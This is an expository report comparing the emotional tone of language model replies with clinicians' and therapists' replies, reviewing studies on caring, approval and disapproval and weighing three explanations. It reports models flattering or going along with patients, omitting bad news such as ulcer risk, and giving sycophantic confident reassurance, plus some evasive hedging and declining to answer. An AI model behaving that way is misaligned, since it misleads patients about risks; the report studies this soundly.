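# Approval, caring and disapproval in language model replies compared with clinicians' replies

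## What is being compared, and the three explanations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many questions that people once took only to a doctor or a counsellor. Researchers comparing the models' replies with clinicians' replies to the same message have often found that the models' replies use more caring wording and contain less correction or disapproval. Positive-affect drift is a consistent shift of this kind, toward approval and caring and away from disapproval, relative to expert text on the same input. "Drift" here means distance from the expert text, not change over time.

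In this invented example, a patient taking sertraline, a common antidepressant, writes, "I've been on sertraline for six weeks and I finally feel like myself again, so I'm stopping it this weekend." One reply is: "Don't stop this weekend. Six weeks is too soon, and stopping suddenly can bring on dizziness, nausea and a return of the depression. Talk to whoever prescribed it first." Another is: "I'm so glad you're feeling like yourself again! It makes complete sense that you'd want to move on, and you clearly know your own body. It's worth checking with your doctor how to come off it."

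The replies differ most obviously in tone, or how the text sounds. They also differ in stance, meaning whether the text supports the patient's belief or plan. The plain reply opposes stopping, and the warm one more or less goes along with it. Their content, meaning the facts and advice, overlaps because both send the patient to the prescriber, but only the plain reply names the risks. Tone and stance can vary independently. For example, "I'm so glad you're better, and I can see why you'd want to stop, but please don't do it this weekend" is warm but opposes the plan. "Fine. Halve the dose for a fortnight, then stop" is curt but agrees with it.

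Much of the worry about warm models comes from treating their tone as evidence of their stance, and three terms help to separate the two. Validation is telling a person that their feelings are understandable, which need not mean agreeing with their beliefs or plans. "It makes complete sense that you'd want to move on" is validation, but "you clearly know your own body" comes close to backing the plan. Warranted correction is disagreement, warning or challenge that a panel of experts thinks the case requires. If such a panel thought that this patient needed to hear "not this weekend", the warm reply withheld a warranted correction. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, so warmth alone is not sycophancy.

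### How a reply becomes a label

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use a classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. The three labels that matter most here, approval, caring and disapproval, are among the 28 in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). Demszky and colleagues collected about 58,000 English comments from Reddit, each with at most 30 words and punctuation marks in total. At least three people read each comment and marked the emotions its writer expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". They could choose several labels, but 83% of the comments received only one.

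Approval is defined as "having or expressing a favorable opinion", disapproval is the same with "unfavorable", and caring is "displaying kindness and concern for others". These definitions describe the wording of a reply, not what the model or doctor feels. The definitions of approval and disapproval also don't specify what the opinion is about, so a classifier could label both "Doctors recommend this drug" and "you're right to stop taking it" as approval.

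Demszky and colleagues listed the words that most strongly mark each emotion. "Not" and "don't" appear in the lists for both approval and disapproval, and the list for caring includes "worry" and "careful". A warning such as "be careful with alcohol while you take this" might therefore be labelled as caring, so a low disapproval score is weak evidence that a reply contains no warning.

To build the classifier, the same team took BERT, an earlier language model, and added a final layer that gives each label its own score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the human raters' choices, after which it can score text that no rater has seen. Because each label has a separate score, a reply can score high on several at once. Researchers commonly reduce these scores to the dominant emotion, which is the label with the highest score for the whole reply. This discards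 much of the information in the scores. For example, a reply with 0.41 for caring and 0.39 for approval (invented figures) counts only as caring, just as a reply with 0.95 for caring does.

Sentiment is a coarser measure that rates text from very negative to very positive, usually with a different classifier. The two measures can disagree. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) applied both to expert-written answers from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. Approval was the dominant emotion in 78.4% of the answers. The sentiment classifier rated 49% of the answers neutral, 37% very negative, and none positive or very positive. This is probably because text about tumours and side effects contains many grim words, which lower the sentiment rating, while confident statements of what is known and recommended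 trigger the approval label. Barone and colleagues interpret the approval as validation and guidance. Guidance is plausible, but these are reference texts with no individual patient to validate, so the label cannot simply mean agreement with the person asking.

### What clinicians do, what they should do, and what patients like

A model's reply can differ from clinical practice, which is what clinicians actually write or say, or from the clinical norm, which is what they should write or say according to professional guidance or expert judgment. The two comparisons differ because practice often falls short of the norm. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) reports a poll of people attending a symposium on breaking bad news at a 1998 cancer conference. About 26% had a consistent plan forRSuch conversations, 52% had some techniques but no overall plan, and 22% had no consistent approach.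 The poll was informal and its audience self-selected, but it suggests that a model that departs from what doctors usually say might be moving toward what their profession recommends.

Whether patients like a reply is a separate question from whether it meets the norm. In the study by Barone and colleagues, experts gave the MedQuAD answers 5 out of 5 for style, while patients gave the same answers 2.3 out of 5 for emotional tone. Patients gave 4.8 to answers from the model Mixtral under a prompt that asked for simple, accessible language. The experts' score deserves little weight because the panel was probably just two people. We infer this from the reported standard deviations, most of which are ones that a pair of whole-number ratings would give.

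The norm depends on the kind of conversation. For bad news, the best-known guidance is SPIKES, an acronym for six steps. The doctor sets up a private meeting (setting), asks what the patient already understands (perception) and how much they want to know (invitation), gives the facts in plain words and small pieces (knowledge), responds to the emotion that follows (emotions), and closes with a plan (strategy and summary). Asking what the patient understands also lets the doctor correct misinformation and notice wishful thinking. At the end, the doctor checks for misunderstandings because patients tend to overestimate what treatment can do.

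Baile and colleagues also warn against excessive bluntness, and they supply sample sentences for the emotional step. Some validate a feeling, such as "I can understand how you felt that way." Others endorse the patient's thinking, such as "You were perfectly correct to think that way." A classifier could easily label the second sentence as approval, so the clinical norm already includes some approval. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, still tell clinicians to validate emotions and address misunderstandings about treatment. For patients who arrive with false information from the internet, they recommend affirming the patient while stressing good evidence.

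The Calgary-Cambridge guide covers the ordinary consultation, from greeting to follow-up. In *Calgary Cambridge*, Kurtz, Silverman and Draper (1998) advise clinicians to accept the legitimacy of the patient's views and feelings without judging, express concern, and acknowledge the patient's efforts to cope. They also advise against reassuring too early and recommend offering another viewpoint where necessary. A clinician following this advice would respond to the sertraline message by accepting the wish to stop as legitimate, then arguing against stopping this weekend. Neither of the two invented replies quite does this.

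By an older ideal, detached concern, a reply can be too caring. Barone and colleagues describe detached concern as calibrated emotional engagement, in which the clinician responds to distress but keeps enough distance to judge clearly.

Open correction is much less acceptable in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit such as drinking. A direct correction that would be sound in a cancer clinic can be poor technique here. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), advises counsellors to affirm clients' strengths and efforts, and to avoid arguing with clients or trying to persuade them that the counsellor is right. An ambivalent client will tend to defend drinking when someone else attacks it. Great Lakes ATTC's practitioner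 handout, *Key Concepts in Motivational Interviewing (MI)*, first advises resisting the "righting reflex", the urge to fix what seems wrong with people and set them promptly on a better course. The draft *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) lists arguing with a client's alternative approach among the marks of the lowest score for partnership.

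SAMHSA asks counsellors for an attitude of acceptance "but not necessarily approval or agreement". It also separates affirmation from praise. Praise such as "I am proud of you" puts the focus on the counsellor, whereas an affirmation such as "You have worked really hard" keeps it on the client. Counsellors challenge clients indirectly, by helping them see the distance between where they are and where they want to be. This is called "develop discrepancy" and is one of the method's four older principles, which SAMHSA (2023) lists in a handout alongside the newer scheme of four processes. Moyers and colleagues instruct coders to distinguish empathy from warmth and to score empathy by the counsellor's effort to understand the client's perspective. A reply full of caring words that showed no understanding of the client's situation would score badly for empathy.

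Some clinicians and patients have reservations about these norms. Salmon argues in *Clinical Communication* that educators should put less emphasis on teaching set behaviours and equip practitioners to make judgments about relationships. In interviews for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, patients thought it important for doctors to learn SPIKES, but some feared that a doctor who followed the protocol strictly would seem more distant. Anyone comparing a model with "the norm" has to specify the setting and whose version of the norm they are using.

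### Three explanations for the gap

Language models acquire their manner in two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, including health leaflets, counselling manuals and doctors' replies on public forums. In preference training, developers adjust the model toward replies that human or automated raters prefer. Typically a rater chooses between two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Either stage could make a model sound warmer than a clinician. Raters who like warmth whatever the subject would reward it in all replies, but texts about good bedside manner could teach a model to be warm only in medical conversations. Knowing how models are trained is not enough to tell which of these happened.

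We use our own notation to compare the explanations. For a given setting, *m* is the average caring score of the models' replies, *c* is the average for clinicians' actual replies, and *n* is the score that replies would get if they followed the clinical norm. Researchers report the gap *m* − *c*.

According to the measurement explanation, much of this gap comes from how the replies are scored. Every score contains some error, and the error may differ between the two kinds of text because one is longer, more polished or more explicit than the other. A kind doctor who writes two hurried lines gives a classifier little evidence of that kindness. If this explanation is right, a change of setting affects the gap only by changing these surface features. The gap should also shrink when researchers match the texts for length and format, and it should vary with the classifier they use.

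The second explanation is that warmth is a general habit of tone. The models' score *m* stays near some constant level *k* whatever the subject, so the gap becomes *k* − *c*. The gap is widest where clinicians are most restrained, as in drug information, and narrow where they are warm. The models should show the same excess warmth in replies about tax forms or broken code, which don't call for it.

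The models may instead follow professional norms. Then *m* is close to *n*, and the gap is roughly *n* − *c*, which is how far ordinary practice falls short of what the profession recommends. The models' tone should change with the norm. They should be affirming and slow to argue with an ambivalent drinker, but more openly corrective with a patient who believes that palliative chemotherapy will cure them. The gap should nearly disappear when the models are compared with clinicians who have the time and training to do what the guidance recommends.

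The gap between a model's score and clinicians' scores in a single setting is not enough to tell whether the model is following a habit or a norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians score 0.2 for caring in drug information and 0.6 in conversations about bereavement. A model that habitually scored 0.7 would show gaps of 0.5 and 0.1, while a model that followed norms of 0.3 and 0.7 would show a gap of 0.1 in both settings. Both models have the same gap in bereavement conversations, so formal tests have to compare how the models' own scores change between settings.

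Disapproval is harder to handle this way because the norm is usually gentle correction, which may never be labelled as disapproval. A model that corrected patients exactly as SPIKES recommends could get a similar score to one that never corrected anyone. To tell them apart, someone has to read the replies for stance and content.

All three explanations can be partly true. A model could adapt its tone to the setting and still add a fixed amount of extra warmth everywhere, while the classifier overestimates the total. A habit could also have begun as a norm. If raters reward a good bedside manner in answers about illness, and training spreads the effect, the model may end up using a consoling tone in answers about spreadsheets. The mix could differ by label. For example, the extra caring might be mostly habit, while the missing disapproval might be mostly good counselling technique or mostly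 an artefact of the labels.

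## Physicians and models answering the same medical questions

People usually rate models' medical replies as much more empathetic than physicians' replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Six compared models' replies directly with physicians', and in five of them raters found the models' replies more empathetic. In one large study, raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. Pooling the four studies with compatible data gave a difference of 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average model reply would score above about 85% of physicians' replies (our calculation). The size of the difference varied considerably among the four studies, which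 tested GPT-4 and older models.

Barone and colleagues ran physicians' and models' answers to the same questions through an emotion classifier. Their study comes closest to showing which words made replies seem empathetic and whether the warmer replies also contained less disapproval, neither of which an empathy rating shows. Their results support a shift toward caring much more strongly than a shift away from disapproval, and some don't look like positivity at all.

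### How Barone and colleagues set up the comparison

Barone and colleagues used about 50 questions from MedQuAD and about 50 from iCliniq, a website where patients ask licensed physicians questions. They chose the MedQuAD questions to cover a wide range of reading difficulty and answer length. The iCliniq questions included ten at each of five levels of urgency. The difference between the sources matters for tone, because MedQuAD answers are institutional health writing for any reader, while an iCliniq answer goes to one person who has described their own symptoms and worries.

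The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose open model Mixtral, and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Gemini often declined to answer without more clinical context, so Barone and colleagues used it only to rewrite physicians' answers. They ran every answer through a sentiment classifier and a GoEmotions classifier, and counted how often each emotion was dominant.

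The study used three prompts, two of which have misleading names. The "base" prompt, meant to show a model's default clinical behaviour, tells the model to answer "in a formal, scientific tone, in the third person". Patients using a chatbot give no such instruction, so the base answers are probably less warm than the answers patients usually get.

The body of the paper describes the "empathy" prompt as an explicit instruction to show more emotional awareness, but the wording in the appendix doesn't mention emotion. It asks for simple and accessible language, short sentences, common words and a good readability score, so we call it the plain-language prompt below. The rewriting prompt supplies the physician's answer and tells the model to make it easier to understand without changing the meaning or adding information. It also asks for "a professional, supportive tone", and is the only one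 of the three prompts to request anything like warmth.

### Approval gives way to caring

Approval was the dominant emotion in 78.4% of physicians' MedQuAD answers, caring in 7.8%, disapproval in 7.8%, and realization, another GoEmotions label, in 5.9%. Under the base prompt, approval was dominant in 92.23% of GPT-5's answers and 86.31% of Claude's. Neither the physicians' approval nor the models' can be flattery, because there was no patient to flatter. Patients also didn't find GPT-5's base answers supportive, rating their emotional tone 2.3 out of 5, the same as the physicians' answers.

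When Mixtral and Med-PaLM rewrote the physicians' answers, approval fell to 23.5% for Mixtral and 19.6% for Med-PaLM, and caring rose to 76.5% for both. Some of the increase in caring is unsurprising because the models were told to use a supportive tone. But the plain-language prompt also raised caring, to 52.9% for Mixtral and 41.2% for Med-PaLM, although it included no instruction to be caring.

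This has at least two possible explanations. Models may have learned that people who explain illness in simple words also tend to sound kind, so asking a model for simple words also makes it sound kinder. Or the classifier may label plain advice addressed to "you" as caring, whatever its tone. Plain-language answers written by people would help to decide between these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

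The evidence on disapproval is much weaker. Its share among the models' MedQuAD answers rarely exceeded 5.9%, compared with 7.8% for physicians, a difference of about one answer in a set of about 50 (our calculation). In many model settings, disapproval was not among the most frequent emotions. It disappeared from Mixtral's rewrites, since approval and caring together account for all of them (also our calculation).

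Those rewrites were supposed to keep the physicians' meaning, and a program that compares the overall meaning of texts gave them an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. The disapproval label can therefore disappear while most of the content stays. But Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the score misses details such as a wrong dose or an omitted item, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the rewrites kept every warning.

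In the study's sample answers about the side effects of ibuprofen, the physician listed stomach pain, nausea and ulcers, especially with high doses or long use. Mixtral's and Med-PaLM's answers also included ulcers. GPT-5's answer listed "mild stomach discomfort, nausea, or dizziness", described the effects as usually temporary, and left ulcers out. Claude's included only discomfort or sensitivity. GPT-5's answer is more reassuring than the physician's mainly because it contains less bad news. An emotion label would not distinguish an answer that leaves out bad news from one that gives all of it more kindly. This is one example, and the study didn't count how often such omissions occurred.

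The physicians' answers on iCliniq were quite different from those on MedQuAD, with caring dominating 33.3% and approval only 2.0%. Caring was much more common in the models' answers, dominating 92% of GPT-5's base answers, 82% of Claude's base answers and 92% of Mixtral's rewrites. GPT-5 and Claude had the same formal prompt as on MedQuAD, so their shift from mostly approval to mostly caring must have come from the questions.

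The large gap in caring between physicians and models on real consultations from iCliniq is the study's clearest evidence of positive-affect drift, but the physicians' figure is uncertain. The emotions that Barone and colleagues list for these physicians add up to only about 43% (our sum), so more than half of their answers have no stated label. Disapproval was not among the common labels for either physicians or models on iCliniq, and the study found no measurable gap in it.

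### More caring, but often more negative

Under the base prompt, the sentiment classifier usually did not rate the models' answers as more positive than the physicians', which suggests that the models were not simply more positive. The table gives the share of answers that the classifier placed in its two negative classes.

| Author of the answer | MedQuAD, very negative | MedQuAD, negative | iCliniq, very negative | iCliniq, negative |
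|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 37% | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Mixtral | 43% | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 45% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 2% | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

Barone and colleagues conclude that base models amplify negative sentiment on MedQuAD. That holds for the "very negative" class, but combining the two negative classes changes the order. By our calculation, 51% of physicians' answers are then negative, compared with 42% for GPT-5, 43% for Mixtral, 59% for Med-PaLM and 86% for Claude. Except for Claude, each model differs from physicians by only a few answers. Almost none of the physicians' or models' text was classed as positive. The main exception was Gemini's rewriting, which was 8% positive on MedQuAD and 18% on iCliniq.

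The classifier rated 82% of Claude's answers "very negative", yet approval was the dominant emotion in 86% of the same answers, so at least two thirds must have been both (our calculation). Barone and colleagues attribute the negative ratings to hedging. They argue that Claude lacked enough clinical context and so gave cautious, evasive answers, and that the classifier treated the uncertainty as negative.

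The iCliniq result fits this account, since patients there supplied plenty of context and Claude's very negative share fell to 6%, the same as the physicians'. The expert ratings fit it less well, because experts gave Claude's base answers on MedQuAD full marks for accuracy and precision, which evasive replies probably wouldn't have earned. Long, technical sentences about disease could also have made the replies rate as more negative, and the study doesn't separate this effect from that of hedging.

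The plain-language prompt and rewriting both reduced the share of very negative answers on MedQuAD, to between 16% and 26% for every model except Claude. Most of the answers that changed became neutral rather than positive. The texts with the most caring were therefore mostly neutral in sentiment, and measuring only sentiment would have missed most of the change.

### What patients and experts preferred

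Patients rated the answers without knowing who had written them, scoring each for ease of understanding, trust, and a supportive, reassuring tone. On MedQuAD they strongly preferred the rewrites, which scored between 4.2 and 4.9 for emotional tone against 2.3 for the physicians' originals. Trust rose from 2.5 to at least 4.5, and ease of understanding from 2.1 to at least 4.4.

All three scores rose together, so patients may have been responding to clarity as much as warmth, since a text they can't follow is unlikely to reassure them. By a standard readability formula, GPT-5's base answers required nearly 17 years of schooling, compared with about 11.5 for the physicians' answers and 10.3 for GPT-5's rewrites.

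The preference nearly disappeared on iCliniq, where physicians had written to actual patients. The physicians' answers scored 4.65 for emotional tone, compared with 4.80 to 4.96 for the rewrites. The base answers from Mixtral and Med-PaLM scored lower than the physicians', at 4.25 and 4.15. Because the scores were close to the maximum of 5, the small difference between the physicians' answers and the rewrites may understate what patients would have noticed on a longer scale. Even so, most of the patients' apparent dissatisfaction with physicians' tone on MedQuAD was a response to health leaflets. The paper doesn't report how many patients took part.

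Experts gave the physicians' answers 5 out of 5 on every criterion in both datasets, so no model could score higher on accuracy, and only scores below 5 are informative. On iCliniq, Claude's base answers scored 5 for accuracy, but its answers under the plain-language prompt scored 1.5. Patients rated the plain-language answers slightly higher than the base answers for tone (4.80 versus 4.70) and trust (4.75 versus 4.65), so if the expert scores are right, patients trusted the less accurate answers a little more.

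The expert scores are weak evidence. The panel was probably two people, as we inferred earlier from the standard deviations, and they seem to have disagreed as much as the scale allows on the iCliniq rewrites. Each of the four models' rewrites has a mean accuracy of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what one score of 1 and one of 5 would produce. Another entry in the table has a mean of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5 for a panel of any size, so the table contains at least one error.

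### When people do the coding

Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, also took questions from iCliniq, but had people code the emotions. They put 100 questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions, as a patient would ask them. Two coders labeled each sentence or phrase with one of six emotions or as neutral. The researchers then ranked the emotions in each reply by how much of the text each one took up.

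Neutral came first in all 100 physicians' replies and in 99 of 100 replies from each chatbot. Compassion came second in 57 of the physicians' replies, 80 of ChatGPT's and 51 of Gemini's, and neither chatbot differed significantly from the physicians. These differences are much smaller than the gap between 33% and 92% that Barone and colleagues report for caring on the same website.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies treated neutral text. Burns and colleagues counted factual statements and ordinary advice, such as a suggestion to see a doctor about a lasting cough, as neutral. "Neutral" is also one of the 28 GoEmotions labels, yet the four emotions that Barone and colleagues report for MedQuAD physicians already add up to about 100%. At least some of those encyclopaedic answers were presumably mainly neutral, so we infer that the researchers may have left that label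 out when they picked the dominant emotion. If so, "caring in 92% of answers" means that caring was the strongest emotion present in those answers, even if it was faint and the answers were mostly neutral.

The coders noticed that a physician would typically express compassion by writing "I understand your concern," while a chatbot would write "You're absolutely right to be concerned" and go on to praise the patient for looking into the problem. In this report's terms, the chatbot is adding approval to validation. The codebook had no category for approval or disapproval, so the counts don't measure how common this was. Chatbots also tended to put their emotional statements at the beginning and end of a reply, with a long factual middle. ChatGPT's replies averaged 477 words and Gemini's 889, against 194 for physicians.

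Gemini's replies also contained more fear, which ranked second in 33 of them, compared with 10 of the physicians' and 11 of ChatGPT's. In the codebook, "fear" covered statements of danger, such as a warning that bleach can harm a skin lesion. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models avoid saying anything unwelcome, although warning of danger differs from disapproving of what a patient plans to do.

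The gap can also disappear in ratings. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), thirty health professionals rated the empathy of explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Physicians' explanations received 43.0% of their scores at 4 or higher, compared with 42.1% for the AI's. When physicians revised the AI's drafts, the figure rose to 85.2%. Physicians may choose their words with particular care when a patient is dying, which would narrow the gap.

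Models can also sound cold. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts assessed 12 conversations in which people consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about a medical scenario they had been assigned. Most of the conversations were polite and factual, with little validation. A model might say it was "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, then list alarming diagnoses without acknowledging how the person might feel reading them.

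The researchers had no clinician baseline, and they chose the longest conversations available, which may have included disproportionately many bad ones. Still, their observation fits the pattern Burns and colleagues describe, with the sympathy concentrated at the opening. Studies that collect only a model's first reply could overestimate its warmth over a whole conversation.

### Differences between models

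Treating the models as one group hides large differences between them. Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, asked eight systems, all built on models from 2024 or earlier, 20 practical questions about depression, anxiety and stress. They varied the stated age, sex or student status of the person asking and collected 2,880 answers. The study had no clinicians' answers for comparison.

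Optimism had the highest average score, at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by fear at 0.62 and sadness at 0.44. Approval averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.21 for Mixtral to 0.33 for Perplexity. Caring averaged only 0.04, with a high of 0.07 for Perplexity. The classifiers for approval and caring came from the same GoEmotions data that Barone and colleagues used. These are average scores rather than shares of dominant emotions, so they don't contradict the high shares for caring on iCliniq. The questions were also more practical than those on iCliniq, with several about costs, tests and side effects.

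The condition affected the emotion scores far more than who was asking. Fear averaged 0.97 in answers about anxiety and 0.32 in answers about depression, while sadness averaged 0.20 and 0.69 respectively. Varastehnezhad and colleagues interpret this as models adapting their emotional tone to the user's problem. A simpler explanation is that an answer about anxiety has to use words like "anxiety" and "worry", which a classifier trained on tweets will tend to score as fear. Only a comparison with clinicians' answers about the same conditions could show whether the models were adapting.

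The study's disapproval scores, including the highest, 0.35 for Mixtral, are unusable. For all eight systems, they are identical to the gratitude scores to three decimal places. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other, and nothing in the paper shows which is correct.

Newer models differ even more. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. The choice between operating on an aneurysm and watching it is often close. They presented each case as a clinician's summary, a neutral account from a patient, an account from a patient afraid of treatment, and an account from a patient afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated. They ran each version five times on each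 model.

A program then searched the 2,010 replies to anxious patients for set phrases. In each table cell, the left figure is for patients afraid of treatment and the right for patients afraid of going untreated.

| Feature of the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic phrase near the start | 0% / 0% | 48% / 28% | 40% / 85% |
| Validation phrase anywhere | 0% / 0.3% | 38% / 51% | 29% / 28% |
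| Clinical disclaimer | 0% / 0.6% | 93% / 96% | 28% / 49% |
| Average length in words | 97 / 99 | 241 / 239 | 113 / 125 |

GPT-5.4 used almost no empathic language with frightened patients, while Gemini opened with it in 85% of replies to patients who feared a rupture. A phrase list can miss sympathy in unusual wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the models. The study compares the models with clinicians only on the treatment decision, which a team of specialists had made for each patient. No clinician wrote to these patients, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 was colder than a neurosurgeon would have been, or Gemini warmer.

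GPT-5.4, which used almost no empathic phrasing, was more easily swayed in its treatment decisions than the warmest model. When the researchers added anxiety to a patient's neutral account, the three models changed from one definite recommendation to another 28 times in total, and GPT-5.4 made 18 of those changes (our calculation). Ten of the 28 changes, including eight of GPT-5.4's, brought the model into line with the specialists' choice. GPT-5.4 also recommended treatment significantly more often than the specialists did, however the researchers framed the case.

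When patients said they were afraid of treatment, Claude mostly reacted differently, switching in ten cases from recommending treatment to giving a noncommittal answer. The count of 28 excludes these cases. Narayan and colleagues attributed the switch to Anthropic's training method but didn't test that explanation.

The researchers are most concerned about Gemini. Its replies to patients afraid of a rupture had the most empathy, the most confident wording and the least hedging, a combination they call sycophantic. Such replies might well make patients more willing to accept poor advice, but the evidence that the advice got worse is slight. When patients expressed this fear, Gemini changed its definite recommendation in only three cases, each time to something other than the specialists' choice.

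GPT-5.4's coldness doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models*, asked six newer models 40 questions about achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. Three gastroenterologists, who didn't know the source of each answer, rated ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the highest for empathy. However, the task differed as well as the model version. GPT-5.4 had to choose a treatment, and it gave its recommendation within the first 50 characters in more than half of its replies. ChatGPT 5.5 answered general questions such as "Is achalasia a type of cancer?", which leave more room for reassurance.

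Gemini also did well in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which five clinicians rated six chatbots on questions about diabetic kidney disease. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest for empathy and ChatGPT-5.5 for accuracy. The empathy scale gave no credit for warm words that played down a risk, so it came closer to measuring good practice than a count of sympathetic phrases would.

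Some comparisons find no large differences between models. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* (2026), which also compared six models, reported a Kendall's W of only 0.120 for empathy. This measure of the size of the differences runs from 0, when the models' ranking changes at random from question to question, to 1, when the ranking is always the same. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* (2026), modest differences in overall scores between pairs of models were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall score combined tone with other qualities such as terminology, so it could have hidden a difference in warmth.

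None of these four studies of patient questions included answers written by clinicians, and neither did *Assessing large language model responses to pediatric depression FAQs* (Jiao, Chen and Zhang, 2026). Its average sentiment scores on 15 questions about childhood depression were 63 for ChatGPT-5, 42 for Microsoft Copilot and 9 for DeepSeek. The paper doesn't name the tool that produced the scores, which makes them hard to interpret. Copilot was also running GPT-5, so the 21-point difference between it and ChatGPT-5, if it is real, must come from how each company set up its product or from chance variation across 15 answers.

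## Therapists and models responding to the same distress

People who write about a family quarrel or a low mood often aren't asking a medical question, and a good reply may mostly ask them for more detail. Researchers comparing models with therapists have therefore counted how often replies reassure, advise or ask questions, as well as assessing their tone. The models usually reassure and praise more than therapists do. They also give more advice and usually ask fewer questions, which researchers would miss if they counted only approval and caring.

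### What 17 therapists and seven chatbots did

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave two invented cases to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. In the first case, a man is caught between his girlfriend and his family. In the second, a person describes depression and social anxiety, then thoughts of suicide. Each case had five or six messages written in advance, so the replies did not change what came next. The therapists typed their replies as if texting a real person and took about 20 minutes on average to answer both cases.

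Two researchers then labelled the replies with codes from the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, a checklist of techniques from different schools of therapy. The table shows how often each code applied on average across both cases. The examples are ours. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if therapists and chatbots really behaved alike.

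| Code | Invented example | Therapists | Chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for elaboration | "What did your parents say when you told them?" | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| Suggestion | "You could introduce her to one relative first." | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.003 |
| Reassurance | "I'm sure your parents will come round." | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Teaching | "Avoiding parties tends to make the fear of them stronger." | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
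| Affirmation | "It's good that you're thinking about everyone's feelings." | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.045 |
| Sympathy | "I'm sorry you're stuck in the middle of this." | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Self-disclosure | "I feel worried reading that." | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| Naming an emotion | "It sounds as if you feel ashamed." | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

Reassurance here means trying to comfort clients or make them more confident about how things will turn out. Affirmation means pointing out something positive in what the client says or does, so it overlaps with approval. Reassurance and sympathy are closer to caring. The study therefore supports the caring and approval parts of positive-affect drift, but none of its eight codes covers disagreement, so it can't show whether the chatbots disapproved less.

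The differences in warmth are based on very few events. We calculate from the average and standard deviation that four therapists reassured once each and the other 13 never did, while the seven chatbots reassured 11 times in total. Scholich and colleagues also ran eight tests and report no correction for multiple comparisons. A common correction would require a P value below about 0.006. By our calculation, only the differences in requests for elaboration and in suggestions would meet that threshold.

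The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words as the therapists, which gave them more room for reassurance and praise. Length can't explain why they asked roughly half as many questions, because they had more room for those too.

Of the seven chatbots, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet were general assistants, Replika and Pi were companion apps designed for friendly personal conversation, and Character.ai and Chai were platforms for user-created characters. All were the versions available in May 2024, so the counts alone are weak evidence about current models.

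### Warmth in newer models and other settings

Newer models still acknowledge or validate people's feelings in most replies. In June 2026, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues sent 54 messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, 2026). The messages ranged from pure venting to requests for practical help, and none involved suicide, self-harm or psychosis. Two coders with clinical training, who didn't know which model had written each reply, found acknowledgement or validation in 145 of the 162 replies (89.5%).

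That figure shows that the habit has persisted, but it doesn't show that the gap with therapists has, because no therapist answered these messages. The category was also broader than validation as defined earlier, since it included empathy, reassurance and encouragement. A single phrase was enough to count, so a therapist who began every reply with "That sounds hard" would have scored 100%. The same three models had written the messages, and they may have described feelings more explicitly than real people do, which would make the feelings easier to validate.

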